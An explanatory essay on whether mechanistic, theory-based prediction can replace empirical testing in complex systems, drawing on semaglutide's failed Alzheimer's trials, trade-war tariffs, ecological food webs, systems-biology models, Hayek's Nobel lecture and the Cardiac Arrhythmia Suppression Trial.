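# Can theory-based prediction replace empirical testing in complex systems such as biology and economics?

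## What is being compared: deriving an effect and measuring it

We can find out what a deliberate change to a system will do by reasoning from how the system works, or by making the change on some scale and measuring what follows. Doctors and economists use both methods, but they disagree about how far they can rely on reasoning without measurement, especially in living bodies and economies, where many parts act on one another at once.

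A deliberate change, such as giving someone a drug or introducing a tariff, is an *intervention*. Semaglutide, the active ingredient in the diabetes and weight-loss drugs Ozempic and Wegovy, mimics GLP-1, a hormone that helps the body make insulin. By the early 2020s there was a reasonable case that it would also slow Alzheimer's disease. Johannsen, Bentsen and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked for the drug's maker, Novo Nordisk, set out that case in *Investigating the effects of semaglutide in early Alzheimer's disease* before the results of the large trials were known. Laboratory work had shown that drugs of this class affect inflammation in the brain, which many researchers believe contributes to the disease, and diabetic patients who took these drugs developed dementia less often. A neurologist could reasonably infer that semaglutide, by reducing inflammation that helps to drive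 the damage, should slow the decline.

One policy example is the tariffs, or taxes on imports, that the United States and China raised against each other from 2018. An economist would expect American buyers to pay more for Chinese goods or look for other suppliers, the American treasury to collect revenue, and Chinese retaliation to reduce what American exporters could earn. According to textbook theory, these effects together should leave the United States somewhat poorer overall once China has retaliated.

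Both arguments depend on the idea of a *mechanism*, a set of parts and activities organized to bring about an outcome, as the chambers and valves of the heart move blood. *Mechanistic reasoning* means inferring an intervention's effect from knowledge of the mechanisms it acts on. Howick (2011), in *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning*, describes it as a chain of inference from a treatment to an outcome patients care about, with the mechanisms as links. On this account, the reasoner needs both a true description of the mechanisms and knowledge of what each one does once somebody intervenes. A *theory-based prediction* is a statement of an intervention's effect, derived through mechanistic reasoning or from a more general theory, before anyone has tried that intervention.

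Bodies and economies are *complex systems*, meaning that they have many interacting parts with feedback, and the effect of changing one part depends on the state of the rest. A tariff on a single good can move the prices of all the others. The standard example in medicine is Benjamin Spock's advice, recalled in *When I use a word . . . Mechanisms and evidence* (Aronson, 2016), to put babies to sleep on their stomachs because a baby lying on its back might inhale its own vomit and die. Parents followed the advice until studies showed that babies should sleep on their backs. Spock may well have been right about the vomit, but *Causal Pluralism in Medicine and its Implications for Clinical Practice* points out that a baby lying face down can also have its airway blocked by a pillow. Understanding one mechanism accurately is of little use if another works against it.

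### How a randomized trial isolates an effect

The *effect* of an intervention is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, describe each patient as having two potential outcomes, one under treatment and one without it, and nobody can ever observe both. If Y(1) and Y(0) stand for these outcomes, the effect on that patient is Y(1) − Y(0), which therefore cannot be observed directly. Researchers can instead hope to estimate the average effect by comparing people who got the treatment with people who did not.

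The comparison is misleading when the two groups differed to begin with. In Bashir and colleagues' example, people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. Richer people have more books and also see the dentist more often, so the difference doesn't show that bookshelves protect against gum disease.

When doctors choose who gets a drug, a useless one can appear to save lives. Suppose that 100 of 200 patients are frail, with a 90% chance of dying within some period, and the other 100 are sturdy, with a 50% chance. Doctors give a new drug that has no effect to the sturdy patients, because they can tolerate it. About 50 of the treated patients die, compared with about 90 of the untreated ones, so the drug seems to have saved 40 lives. If a coin flip decided who got the drug instead, each group would contain roughly 50 frail and 50 sturdy patients, about 70 would die in each, and the apparent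 benefit would disappear. A *randomized trial* assigns the intervention by chance in this way, so that the groups differ systematically only in whether they received it. This balances frailty between the groups even if nobody has measured it or thought of it.

The word "systematically" matters in that definition because chance differences remain. *Preventing false discovery of heterogeneous treatment effect subgroups in randomized trials* contains a simulated trial, in which the researchers set the true effect themselves. Of 100 simulated patients on a combination of two drugs, 46 died; of 100 on a single drug, 70 did. The estimated effect is 0.46 − 0.70 = −0.24, or 24 fewer deaths per hundred. The true effect was 20 fewer. The difference of four came from chance, and it is unremarkable for groups of this size because the standard error, the usual measure of how far chance moves such an estimate,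 is about seven deaths per hundred. Groups a hundred times as large would reduce it to about 0.7. Deaton and Cartwright, in *Understanding and misunderstanding randomized controlled trials*, complain that enthusiasts forget the role of chance. Randomization makes the estimate right on average, but it does not automatically give a precise answer or make the two groups equal in everything except the treatment, and a serious imbalance becomes unlikely only when the groups are large.

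Cummings, Atri and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy and safety of oral semaglutide 14 mg (flexible dose)*, report on evoke and evoke+, two large Novo Nordisk trials that randomly assigned 3,808 people with early Alzheimer's disease to semaglutide or a placebo. The main measure was an 18-point impairment scale on which higher scores are worse, and participants started at 3.7 on average. After two years, the semaglutide group in evoke had worsened by 2.3 points. A doctor who had treated only these patients could not have told whether the drug had failed or had slowed a steeper decline. Comparison with the placebo group settles the question, because that group also worsened by 2.3 points. In evoke+, the semaglutide group worsened by 2.2 points and the placebo group by 2.1. The 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance, are compatible with a benefit of at most about a third of a point.

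Semaglutide did lower a marker of inflammation in the blood, and according to *GLP-1 and GIP class drugs have neuroprotective properties* it also lowered several markers of Alzheimer's disease in the fluid around the brain, including forms of the protein tau. These are *surrogate outcomes*, which researchers measure in place of the outcome people care about, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. If the trials had measured only these markers, the drug would have looked like a success, much as antiarrhythmic drugs did when doctors judged them by the irregular heartbeats they suppressed. Even in a perfectly randomized trial, if only a surrogate is measured, the decisive step from the surrogate to the patient's health remains an untested theoretical prediction.

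A randomized trial is one disciplined way of measuring an effect. *Trial and error* is the wider practice of trying variants, measuring the results and keeping what works, with or without knowing why. Theory may suggest which variants to try, but only the measured results determine which are kept.

### Learned models, hunches and forecasts

Three other things pass for theory-based prediction, and their successes and failures tend to end up on its account.

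A *learned model* is a predictor fitted to many past results, and it need not represent any mechanism. Yellow fingertips help to predict gum disease because smoking causes both, but cleaning the fingers does not prevent the disease. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, apply this point to simulations of social life that run on large language models. Such a simulation may reproduce a pattern of human behavior very well through a process unrelated to how people produce it. That may not matter where researchers can check its output against observed results. They cannot do this for a new intervention, and Zhao and colleagues conclude that a model without the relevant causal structure cannot show what would happen.

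That seems too strong for one kind of learned model. If the past results are the measured effects of many randomized trials, a model might predict the next similar trial quite well without containing any mechanism. Its success could help researchers run fewer trials, but it would be little evidence for theory-based prediction, because the model's predictions would depend on earlier tests.

An expert's hunch is different again. An experienced physician may correctly sense that a treatment will disappoint without being able to lay out steps that a colleague could check. *Reinforced reasoning in medicine* stresses that mechanistic reasoning requires evidence of the mechanism, so a psychologically compelling story about the body is not enough to turn a hunch into mechanistic reasoning. In practice, a prediction can combine several of these sources. The case for semaglutide rested partly on mechanisms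 and partly on the records of diabetic patients, so its failure does not count against mechanistic reasoning alone. Nor does the failure cleanly refute the records. Li and Gozes (2026), in *AI-enabled drug repurposing in Alzheimer's disease*, note that the records concerned new diagnoses of dementia among people with diabetes, whereas the trials enrolled people who already had Alzheimer's disease.

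The confusion between an effect and a *forecast* causes the most trouble in economics. A forecast is a statement about what the world will look like at some later date. An effect is a comparison between two versions of that date, one with the policy and one without. Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, write an economic model as y = f(τ, ε), where y stands for outcomes such as prices, τ for the policies of interest and ε for every other shock that hits the economy. Between a year 0 before the tariffs and a year 1 after them, both τ and ε change. The observed change then splits into two parts:

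- f(τ₁, ε₁) − f(τ₀, ε₁), the effect of the tariffs, given everything else that happened;
- f(τ₀, ε₁) − f(τ₀, ε₀), the change that the other shocks would have caused without any tariffs.

Suppose an economist correctly predicts that a tariff raises the price of an import by 3%. In the same year, a new factory opens abroad and pushes the price down by 5%. The price falls by about 2%, and anyone who compares the prediction with next year's figures will conclude that the economist got even the direction wrong. Other shocks can also cancel a bad model's errors and make it look accurate. In simulations, Adão and colleagues found that the correlation between a model's predictions and the data could rise as the model's error about the policy's effect on welfare grew.

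They subtract the predicted effect from the observed change in each price. If the prediction was right, the remainder reflects only other shocks and should be unrelated to which goods the tariffs hit, provided that governments did not choose those goods in response to the same shocks. A prominent model of the US–China trade war passed this test for the trade war's effect on American welfare. Testing a theory of effects therefore requires more than observing what happens; it also requires a comparison group or an argument that can replace one.

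### Four jobs for a prediction

How good a prediction has to be depends on its intended use. *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (Ravichandran, 2026) argues that theoretical models should likewise be judged by their purpose, which may be to reproduce a phenomenon, explain it or suggest an intervention. One of its examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move only when too few of their neighbors resemble them. The model shows that mild preferences could divide a city, but not that they divided any real one, let alone what a housing subsidy would do there.

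Predictions of effects can be used in four different ways. The least demanding is to suggest what to test. Aronson, who is elsewhere very critical of mechanisms, readily accepts this use of them. The reasoning about semaglutide served this purpose reasonably well, because it produced a hypothesis worth testing in a trial, and the trial gave an answer.

Researchers also use prediction to rank candidates when there are too many to test. Li and Gozes cite a review of 124 studies that together proposed 573 existing drugs for use against Alzheimer's disease. Nobody will run 573 large trials, so researchers need a way to choose which drugs to test first. Li and Gozes think that computational methods have improved the ranking, but up to July 2026 they had found no drug nominated this way that later proved effective in a late-stage Alzheimer's trial.

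Theory can also be used to interpret a trial's result or extend it to people the trial left out. *Considering evoke and evoke+ outcomes for future Alzheimer's disease drug development* (Mecca, 2026) discusses possible reasons why semaglutide failed. Little of the drug reaches the brain, and the participants did not have raised inflammation, so there was little for it to reduce. Explanations are easy to produce after the fact, but these affect what the next trial should test. If they are right, the drug might still help people with obesity or diabetes who start it early. *Popular GLP-1 weight loss drugs linked to potential effects on brain health* (Gray, 2026) reports a similar suggestion made to *Newsweek* by Stina Börchers, first author of a review of the question in *Science*. No trial has yet settled whether the drug helps these people.

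The last use of a derived effect is to replace the test, by adopting a treatment or policy on the strength of the derivation without measuring its effect. Aronson calls it "a capital mistake" to justify a course of action in this way. Howick disagrees, at least for some cases. A large goiter, a swelling of the thyroid gland, can press on the windpipe. Good studies had shown that radiotherapy shrinks goiters and is generally safe, and a smaller obstruction obviously lets more air through. Researchers ran a trial anyway and found that breathing improved, and Howick wondered whether the trial had been ethical. The example is fair but rather unusual, because the causal chain was short and earlier studies had already measured every link except the last and most obvious.

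The question of whether theory-based prediction can replace empirical testing concerns only this last job, and a prediction that does it badly can still do the others well. Suppose that one in fifty untried drugs works, and that one in five of those that theory recommends does. A health service that prescribed the recommended drugs without trials would give patients an ineffective drug four times out of five and would have no way to tell. A company that used the same theory to choose which drugs to test would find ten times as many effective drugs as it would by testing the same number at random.

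## The argument that effects cannot be derived in complex systems

A doctor who prescribed semaglutide for Alzheimer's disease because it reduces inflammation would be betting that nothing else about the drug, the disease or the patient cancels the benefit. There is a general argument that bets of this kind are bad ones in a complex system, whatever the drug or policy. It concerns *pathways*, the chains of causes that lead from an intervention to an outcome, and it goes like this:

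1. The net effect of an intervention is the sum of its effects along all the pathways.
2. In a complex system, people know only some of the pathways.
3. The unknown pathways can together be strong enough to reverse the sign of the total, so that an expected benefit turns out to be a harm.
4. Therefore an effect derived from the known pathways is unreliable, even as to its sign.

Spock's advice fits the pattern, because he overlooked the pathway involving the pillow. A trial avoids this problem because it changes the real system, so every pathway contributes to the measured difference, including any that nobody has thought of. The argument therefore supports empirical testing as well as pessimism about how much anyone knows.

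### How quickly small doubts add up

Even a single pathway can fail at any of its links. For semaglutide to slow Alzheimer's disease by the proposed route, six things must be true: the drug acts on the brain, it lowers inflammation there, patients have enough inflammation for this to matter, the inflammation is a cause of the damage, the damage is still avoidable, and avoiding it makes a difference to memory and daily life. If a neurologist is 90% confident of each link and the links are independent, the probability that all six hold is 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

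The probability that the whole chain holds depends a good deal on whether the links are independent. It is 0.9 if the links all hold or all fail together, and 0.4 if no two ever fail together. Evidence about the links matters even more. At 99% confidence in each, six independent links all hold 94% of the time. Howick thought doctors were in roughly this position with radiotherapy for goiter. If the chain breaks, the drug has no effect through this mechanism, but it might still help or harm through another.

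The second calculation covers those other routes. Suppose the known pathway contributes +1 and the reasoner has missed k others, whose contributions are independent, each with mean zero and standard deviation s. The variances of independent contributions add, so their sum has standard deviation s√k. If the sum is roughly normal, the true net effect is negative with probability Φ(−1/(s√k)), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

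With s = 0.5, a typical missed pathway is half as strong as the known one. The sign predicted from the known pathway is then wrong 16% of the time with four missed pathways and 31% of the time with sixteen. As k grows, the error rate approaches 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The assumptions of independence and zero mean are both doubtful. One unnoticed feature of a patient, such as a weak liver, can raise the concentration of a drug throughout the body and strengthen many unwanted effects at once, so missed pathways may be correlated. A mean of zero implies that an unknown pathway is as likely to help as to hurt, which is probably too kind to drugs, since random interference with a working body tends to do harm. Elsewhere the missed pathways may reinforce the known one. The answer for sixteen missed pathways changes a lot with these details:

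| The sixteen missed pathways | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|
| Independent, zero on average, s = 0.5 | 31% |
| The same, but any two have a correlation of 0.2 | 40% |
| The same as the first row, but the system also cancels 80% of the known effect | 46% |
| The same as the first row, but each adds 0.05 on average in the known direction | 18% |
| The same as the first row, but fifteen of them have s = 0.05 | 3% |

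So the third premise holds only if the missed pathways are numerous and fairly strong, or if the system counteracts the change. Many weak pathways are not enough. A doctor also cannot use the formula to judge how far to trust a particular prediction, because nobody knows k and s for pathways that nobody has found. We can estimate them only from a record of past predictions and results. For example, if 16% of predictions of some kind had the wrong sign, that would correspond to s√k = 1.

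### Feedback, compensation and thresholds

Biological systems often counteract interventions. When a drug widens the blood vessels to lower blood pressure, the heart beats faster and the kidneys retain more salt and water, which both raise the pressure again. In the simplest model of such *compensation*, an intervention pushes the outcome by u, and the system pushes back by g for every unit the outcome moves. The net change x is then u − gx, so x = u/(1 + g). If g is 4, the outcome changes by only a fifth of u. This feedback cannot reverse the sign of the effect by itself, but it leaves an effect small enough that other pathways can easily reverse it.

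Thresholds cause a different problem. *Simulating is not always understanding* (Gelens, Fábregas-Tejeda and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle of cell division in frog embryos. The cell keeps making a protein called cyclin B, which activates an enzyme. The enzyme drives the cell into division through a switch with two stable states, so the cell flips between them instead of changing gradually. Once the cell is dividing, it destroys the cyclin, the enzyme's activity falls, and the cell flips back.

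Suppose a cell changes state when the activity of such an enzyme falls to 50 units, and a drug lowers that activity by 20. A cell at 90 drops to 70 and stays in the same state, while a cell at 60 drops to 40 and changes state. Two drugs that each lower activity by 20 might have no effect on the state of the cell at 90 when given separately but change it when given together, because activity would then fall to 50. The first premise is therefore not strictly true, since effects along different pathways add up only if the intervention is small or the system responds in proportion. This makes prediction harder, as it requires knowing the state of the system as well as its pathways.

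### Food webs whose responses could not be signed

Ecologists have studied the third premise more directly than anyone else, because they often want to know how removing some of one species will affect another. Suppose a fishery kills seals to get more hake. Fewer seals eat hake, which adds 0.4 units of hake. But seals also eat a second fish that preys on hake. The cull leaves 0.6 more units of this second fish, and each unit reduces hake by 0.6 units, for a loss of 0.36. Overall, the cull adds 0.04 units of hake. If each unit of the second fish instead reduces hake by 0.7 units, the loss is 0.42 and the cull leaves the fishery with less hake, so an error of one part in six in a single number reverses the prediction.

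The same calculation works for a whole food web. Ecologists put the direct effects of the species on one another's growth into a matrix, A. If p is a small, lasting push on the species' growth rates and x is the resulting change in their numbers, the populations settle where growth is zero again, so Ax + p = 0 and x = −A⁻¹p. Iles and Novak (2016), in *Complexity Increases Predictability in Allometrically Constrained Food Webs*, show how to expand this inverse into a sum over pathways of increasing length, in which each indirect effect is the product of the direct effects along its pathway. The first premise therefore follows from algebra when the push is small.

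In 1988 the ecologist Peter Yodzis used this method to test whether anyone could predict which species in a food web would increase and which would decrease without knowing the interaction strengths precisely. He drew plausible strengths at random and found that a species that increased under one set very often decreased under another, even though the same species ate the same prey in both. Novak, Wootton and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge*, later found that this indeterminacy became serious in webs with as few as 25 or so interactions between pairs of species. They also found that even poor estimates of the strengths predicted responses better, on average, than knowing only whether each interaction was positive or negative. This casts doubt on a good deal of medical reasoning, which often considers only the direction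 of each effect, for example that a drug blocks a receptor, which reduces a hormone.

Iles and Novak dispute the extent of this pessimism. Earlier studies had mostly drawn interaction strengths from the same distribution regardless of the food web's size. Iles and Novak instead derived them from body size, which governs how fast animals burn energy and how much they can eat, and simulated 5,000 webs that started with 10 to 60 species. Most interactions were very weak and a few were very strong. An indirect effect is the product of the strengths of the links along its path, so three links of strength 0.1 produce an effect of 0.001, and a single weak link nearly eliminates the effect.

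They then changed the interaction strengths by up to a factor of ten and counted how many net effects kept their sign. Larger webs were still harder to predict, but among webs of a given size, those with more feeding links were easier, the opposite of what counting pathways would suggest. Knowing only the strongest 5% of interactions accurately helped considerably, especially in large, densely connected webs. This is the situation in the last row of the table above, where nearly all the missed pathways are too weak to matter. Aufderheide, Rudolf and colleagues (2013), in *How to predict community responses to perturbations*, likewise found that ecologists can save effort by measuring some elements of a web much more precisely than others.

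This reply is good but partial. Predictions for large webs with few links were still only slightly better than a coin flip, and Iles and Novak acknowledge that large natural webs may well be of this kind. Their "true" responses also came from the model itself, so the study shows what follows if body size governs interactions, which it may not do in real ecosystems. Some field evidence supports them. In experiments they cite on 18 rocky-shore communities, indirect effects accounted for between 22% and 68% of the change, and their share did not grow with the number of species. Even so, a 68% share is enough to reverse a prediction that considered only direct effects.

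In some systems the third premise is false. Giordano and Altafini (2017), in *Qualitative and quantitative responses to press perturbations in ecological networks*, prove that in a class of networks, including those in which all the species benefit one another, the signs of the direct effects determine the signs of the responses, whatever the strengths of those effects. Effects cannot cancel when every pathway pushes in the same direction. But anyone relying on this result has to know that there are no opposing pathways, so the second premise still matters.

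A model can fit the data well even when it omits part of the system. Taylor, in *The hidden complexity of simple models*, discusses a 1969 experiment on four kinds of protozoa that competed for food. A model fitted to their numbers matched them fairly well and correctly predicted which species could live together, but it also implied that in three of the six pairs one species was preying on the other. Taylor suspects that the protozoa affected one another through the bacteria they all ate, which the model omitted. To see whether this could happen, he constructed an artificial community of eight species and looked for the best model of the five animals alone, leaving out the three plants. That model tracked the animals' populations closely, but it represented the top consumer as the prey of animals that the consumer actually ate. The interactions it estimated between the animals included the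 effects of the hidden plants, and Taylor warns that such a model could fail if the hidden part changed.

Badger culling in Britain may have had the opposite of its predicted effect in some areas. Badgers carry bovine tuberculosis, so killing them should reduce the disease in cattle. In a large randomized trial, widespread culling reduced it by 19% inside the culled areas but raised it by 29% in the surrounding land, according to The Scientist's *Cattle not helped by UK badger cull*. The usual explanation is that culling breaks up the badgers' territories and the survivors roam farther. Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024), in *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses*, reanalyzed the data and again found a probable increase outside the culled areas. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025), in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, object to their statistical methods and argue that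 culling had no effect. The increase is therefore uncertain, but neither analysis fully supports the prediction that culling reduces the disease. The case also shows a limit of empirical testing, since statisticians were still disputing the trial's result about twenty years after it ended.

### Cell models with too many unknown numbers

One possible way around the second premise is to write down every known part of a system and have a computer add up the pathways. Biologists have tried this with cells. Their models use equations for how quickly molecules form, break down and act on one another. Each equation contains *parameters*, such as reaction rates, most of which nobody has measured in a living cell.

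In *Universally Sloppy Parameter Sensitivities in Systems Biology Models* (2007), Gutenkunst, Waterfall and colleagues examined 17 models with between about ten and more than two hundred parameters each. Every model's behavior depended heavily on a few combinations of parameters, which they call stiff, and hardly at all on many others, which they call sloppy. In all but one, producing the same change in behavior required a change more than a thousand times as large in the sloppiest combination as in the stiffest.

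For example, suppose a cell makes a protein at rate a and removes it at a rate of b times the amount present, so that the amount settles at a/b. If biologists measure an amount of 2, a and b might be 2 and 1, or 200 and 100. The measurement determines the ratio of a to b but barely constrains either value. The model can still predict that a drug that halves production will halve the amount, because every pair that fits the measurement gives that result. It cannot predict how fast the protein would disappear if production stopped, because that depends on b alone.

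Gutenkunst and colleagues showed the same thing in a model of how rat cells respond to growth signals. Several of them had earlier helped fit the model's 48 parameters to 68 data points from 14 experiments. Every parameter remained uncertain by at least a factor of 50. But the fitted model predicted within a narrow range how the signaling protein ERK would behave when a growth factor stimulated the cells and a drug blocked one branch of the network. Experiments confirmed some of the model's predictions about interventions.

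They then asked what would happen if biologists measured the parameters one at a time instead. To match the fitted model, biologists would have to know each of the 24 parameters that mattered for the ERK prediction to within about 25%. For about 18 of the 24, knowing that one parameter only to within a thousandfold range made the prediction practically useless, even if the other 23 were measured that precisely.

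This paper supports both sides of the argument. Deriving the behavior of a whole system from separate knowledge of its parts, as most mechanistic reasoning does, looks extremely fragile, because one poorly known link is usually enough to make the prediction wrong. But a theory fitted to measurements of the whole system can predict the effect of a new intervention quite precisely, even while most of the theory's details remain uncertain. The argument's conclusion is too strong if it rules this out. Fitting the model requires earlier experiments on the same system, so this approach reduces testing but does not eliminate it.

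The uncertainty range around a prediction from a fitted model accounts for wrong parameter values, but not for missing pathways. Gutenkunst and colleagues note that one pathway in a model, with its parameters adjusted, may be standing in for two in the real cell. Such a model could fit every past experiment and still wrongly predict the effect of a drug that blocks only one of the two.

Models have since become much larger. In 2012 researchers published a simulation of an entire bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, and in 2026 another group published one that follows a cell with a minimal set of genes through its whole cycle in space and time. Gelens and colleagues admire these as technical achievements but doubt that they have explained much yet. The models have far more free parameters than the data can determine, and many of the values come from related organisms or from different experimental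 conditions. A simulation may therefore reproduce what a cell does without correctly representing how the cell does it.

They illustrate this with two models of the frog embryo's cell cycle. One describes the molecules behind the switch and has 13 free parameters. The other replaces those molecules with a curve that biologists measured directly, which leaves three. Both produce almost the same oscillations. In the detailed model, however, errors in the internal rates can compensate for errors in how fast the cell makes and destroys cyclin. A cycle of about 40 minutes is therefore compatible with a much wider range of those two speeds in the detailed model than in the simpler one, though more measurements could narrow the range.

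Gelens and colleagues are mainly concerned with understanding, and they accept that a model may forecast well without providing any, so their criticism does not show that whole-cell models predict badly. But part of what they mean by understanding is knowing what would happen if someone altered a component, which is what a doctor or drug company wants to know. On this point their criticism supports the argument, because a model's match with undisturbed cells is weak evidence that it will be right about disturbed ones. The direct way to find out is to disturb some cells and compare the results with the model's predictions, as benchmarks for gene perturbation models now do.

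### Hayek on patterns and particulars

The best-known version of this argument in economics comes from Friedrich Hayek's Nobel lecture, *The Pretence of Knowledge* (1974). Following the scientist Warren Weaver, Hayek distinguishes two kinds of complexity. In unorganized complexity, statistics can replace information about individual elements, so a physicist can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. In organized complexity, the outcome also depends on how the elements are connected, so averages are not enough. Hayek put markets and much of biology in the second group.

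Prices in a market depend on what millions of people know about their own needs, skills and opportunities. No economist can collect all this knowledge, so although economists can write equations for the whole market, they will never be able to fill in the numbers. Hayek thought the equations were still valuable as a description of how the market's parts affect one another. But he concluded that economists must settle for *pattern predictions*, which describe the general character of what will happen but not the details. For example, an economist might be able to predict that prices will move until supply matches demand, but not what those prices will be.

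A similar distinction appears in ecology. *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths* finds that order-of-magnitude estimates are good enough to predict whether a community will return to equilibrium after a small disturbance, although small errors ruin predictions about individual species. Hayek's distinction therefore seems sound, and it explains how a theory can be informative about a system but useless for choosing how to intervene in it.

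Hayek believed that the main obstacle to prediction was a lack of data. He said a computer could easily work out the prediction if it had all the particular facts. Scheall, in *Lesser degrees of explanation*, argues that Hayek's own account implies a second obstacle, in the theories themselves. If Scheall is right, economists with complete data might still lack some of the equations they need.

Whether Hayek's conclusion counts against deriving policy from theory depends on what a policymaker needs to know. Sometimes a predicted pattern is enough, because it includes the direction of the effect. Hayek himself told his audience that governments which had fought unemployment by raising total spending had made large-scale unemployment inevitable later on. He derived this from a theory of relative prices that he admitted economists could not test statistically. By the standard of the argument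 above, he was deriving an effect in a complex system with unmeasured pathways, and he did so with great confidence. His lecture is better as a warning about such derivations than as an example of how to avoid them. He also offers little support to people who would rather measure, since one of his main complaints was that economists treat whatever they can measure as important and ignore the rest.

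### Why aircraft and weather are different

Complexity alone does not prevent prediction. An airliner has an enormous number of interacting parts, and the atmosphere is at least as complex as a food web, yet engineers can calculate how a new wing will behave and meteorologists can usually predict tomorrow's weather. The argument that effects cannot be derived works only if its premises are true of the particular system, and for several reasons they are less true of aircraft and the atmosphere than of biological and economic systems.

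One reason engineers and meteorologists can make successful forecasts is that they already have most of the equations. Air follows the same laws of motion over every wing. By contrast, the chemist Ashutosh Jogalekar says in Scientific American's *Why it's hard to explain drug discovery to physicists* that people in his field would be lucky to find 99 laws that describe 3% of it. Every pairing of a drug and a protein has its own peculiarities, and no equation predicts a drug's side effects from its chemical structure. But Jogalekar also says that physicists cannot handle clouds from first principles alone, so known equations can only partly explain why forecasts succeed.

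Aircraft are also *modular*. Their designers divide them into parts that affect one another in a few intended ways, so an engineer can change the cabin lighting without recalculating the lift. According to Taylor, a modeler can safely ignore the rest of a system when its hidden parts settle down much faster than the parts under study, or when the interactions among the parts under study are strong enough to override outside influences. He insists that modelers demonstrate this independence rather than assume it. Aircraft designers work hard to create it, but the body did not evolve to make the effects of drugs easy to isolate, and it often uses one molecule for several unrelated purposes.

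The other large difference is how often people find out that they were wrong. A meteorologist who forecasts rain for tomorrow can check the forecast the next day, several hundred times a year, and new observations correct the starting point of each forecast before its errors can grow very far. Researchers on evoke and evoke+ followed patients for two years to learn whether one prediction about one drug was right. Aircraft engineers test materials, engines and model wings long before they assemble anything, and then pilots fly the finished aircraft for many hours before it carries passengers. Aviation is therefore a poor example of theory replacing tests, since its theory is excellent partly because a century of tests has corrected it.

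Weather forecasts predict what the weather will do, not the effect of an intervention. When people do intervene, for instance by seeding clouds to produce rain, the effect is hard to predict, as in other complex systems. Researchers have spent decades trying to establish how much extra rain cloud seeding produces.

Parts of a body or an economy can resemble an aircraft more than a food web. The goiter that presses on a windpipe is one example, because the causal chain is short and nothing in the neck works to restore the obstruction once it is removed. The argument from unknown pathways is weak in such cases, so anyone who uses it against a particular prediction should be able to give a reason to think the system is more like a food web than a windpipe.

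## When a plausible mechanism misled doctors

In the 1980s many heart doctors thought preventing sudden death after a heart attack was a fairly simple problem. A heart attack can damage the heart's muscle and electrical system, and the left ventricle, the main pumping chamber, may then contract before it has filled. These extra beats can lead to ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic quivering that kills quickly unless someone shocks the heart back into rhythm. Heart attack survivors with frequent extra beats were about four times as likely to die as other survivors. Two new drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very effectively, so it seemed obvious that they would prevent sudden deaths.

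Earlier trials had not shown that such antiarrhythmic drugs saved lives. But doctors widely believed that the drugs must do so, and prescribed the new ones more and more, as DeMets and Friedman recall in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*.

### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In June 1987 the trial, known as CAST, began enrolling heart attack survivors whose extra beats caused few symptoms or none. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored it, and it tested encainide, flecainide and a third drug, moricizine. Each patient first tried one or more of the drugs without blinding. Patients entered the main trial only if their extra beats fell by at least 80%, their rhythm did not get worse and they could tolerate the drugs. The investigators then randomly assigned each of them to the drug that had worked or to a matching placebo.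 According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), 1,727 of the first 2,309 patients reached randomization. This design strongly favored the theory, because the drugs had already suppressed the extra beats of everyone in the comparison.

The investigators planned to enroll 4,400 patients, which would give them a 90% chance of detecting a 30% reduction in sudden deaths. They chose a one-tailed test, which looks only for a benefit. They did not aim to prove harm, and they expected the trial's safety board to stop a harmful trial long before harm was proven. At a meeting before enrollment began, the board asked for stronger evidence of benefit and added a warning boundary for harm, although nobody expected to need it.

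In September 1988 the board saw the first results, with the groups labeled only by code. There had been 3 sudden deaths among 576 patients in one group and 19 among 571 in the other. These were only about 5% of the deaths the board expected to see by the end, so its members did not ask which group was which and agreed to meet again in six months. The gap was partly an accident of slow paperwork, since deaths that clinics had not yet reported would have made it 10 against 22. By April 1989 the board knew which group was which. Of the patients on encainide or flecainide, 56 had died, compared with 22 of those on placebo, and the board recommended stopping both drugs. After the last reports came in, the count was as follows:

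| Deaths and cardiac arrests | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| From a disturbed heart rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| From other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| From other causes | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 26 |

This amounts to about one extra death or cardiac arrest for every 21 patients treated, over ten months on average. A doctor who gave the drugs to 50 such patients would have seen about four die or have a cardiac arrest instead of about two, and could easily have blamed the original heart attacks. Howick cites an estimate that antiarrhythmic drugs caused more deaths in a single year than combat did in the whole Vietnam War.

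Moricizine had caused no visible harm by then, and the few deaths slightly favored it, so the board let that part of the trial continue. Until then, everybody had taken a drug during the two-week opening phase, so nobody could tell whether the drugs killed people in their first days of treatment. The investigators now compared moricizine with a placebo during that phase too. Seventeen patients on moricizine died suddenly, compared with three on placebo, and the trial ended in 1991. The table above leaves out anyone whom encainide or flecainide killed during the opening phase, so it may understate their harm.

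It is unclear which step in the reasoning was wrong. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but the beats may be only a sign of a badly damaged heart rather than a cause of death. If so, suppressing them would neither prevent deaths nor cause them. More patients died on the drugs than on placebo, so the drugs must also have done harm in some other way. Nonfatal heart attacks were about equally common in both groups, but 11 patients on the drugs and 3 on placebo died when another heart attack left the heart unable to pump enough blood. The drugs may have made a new heart attack harder to survive, but the investigators did not establish how the drugs killed people. The original theory might even have been partly right, with the drugs saving a few patients by suppressing the beats and killing many more in another way.

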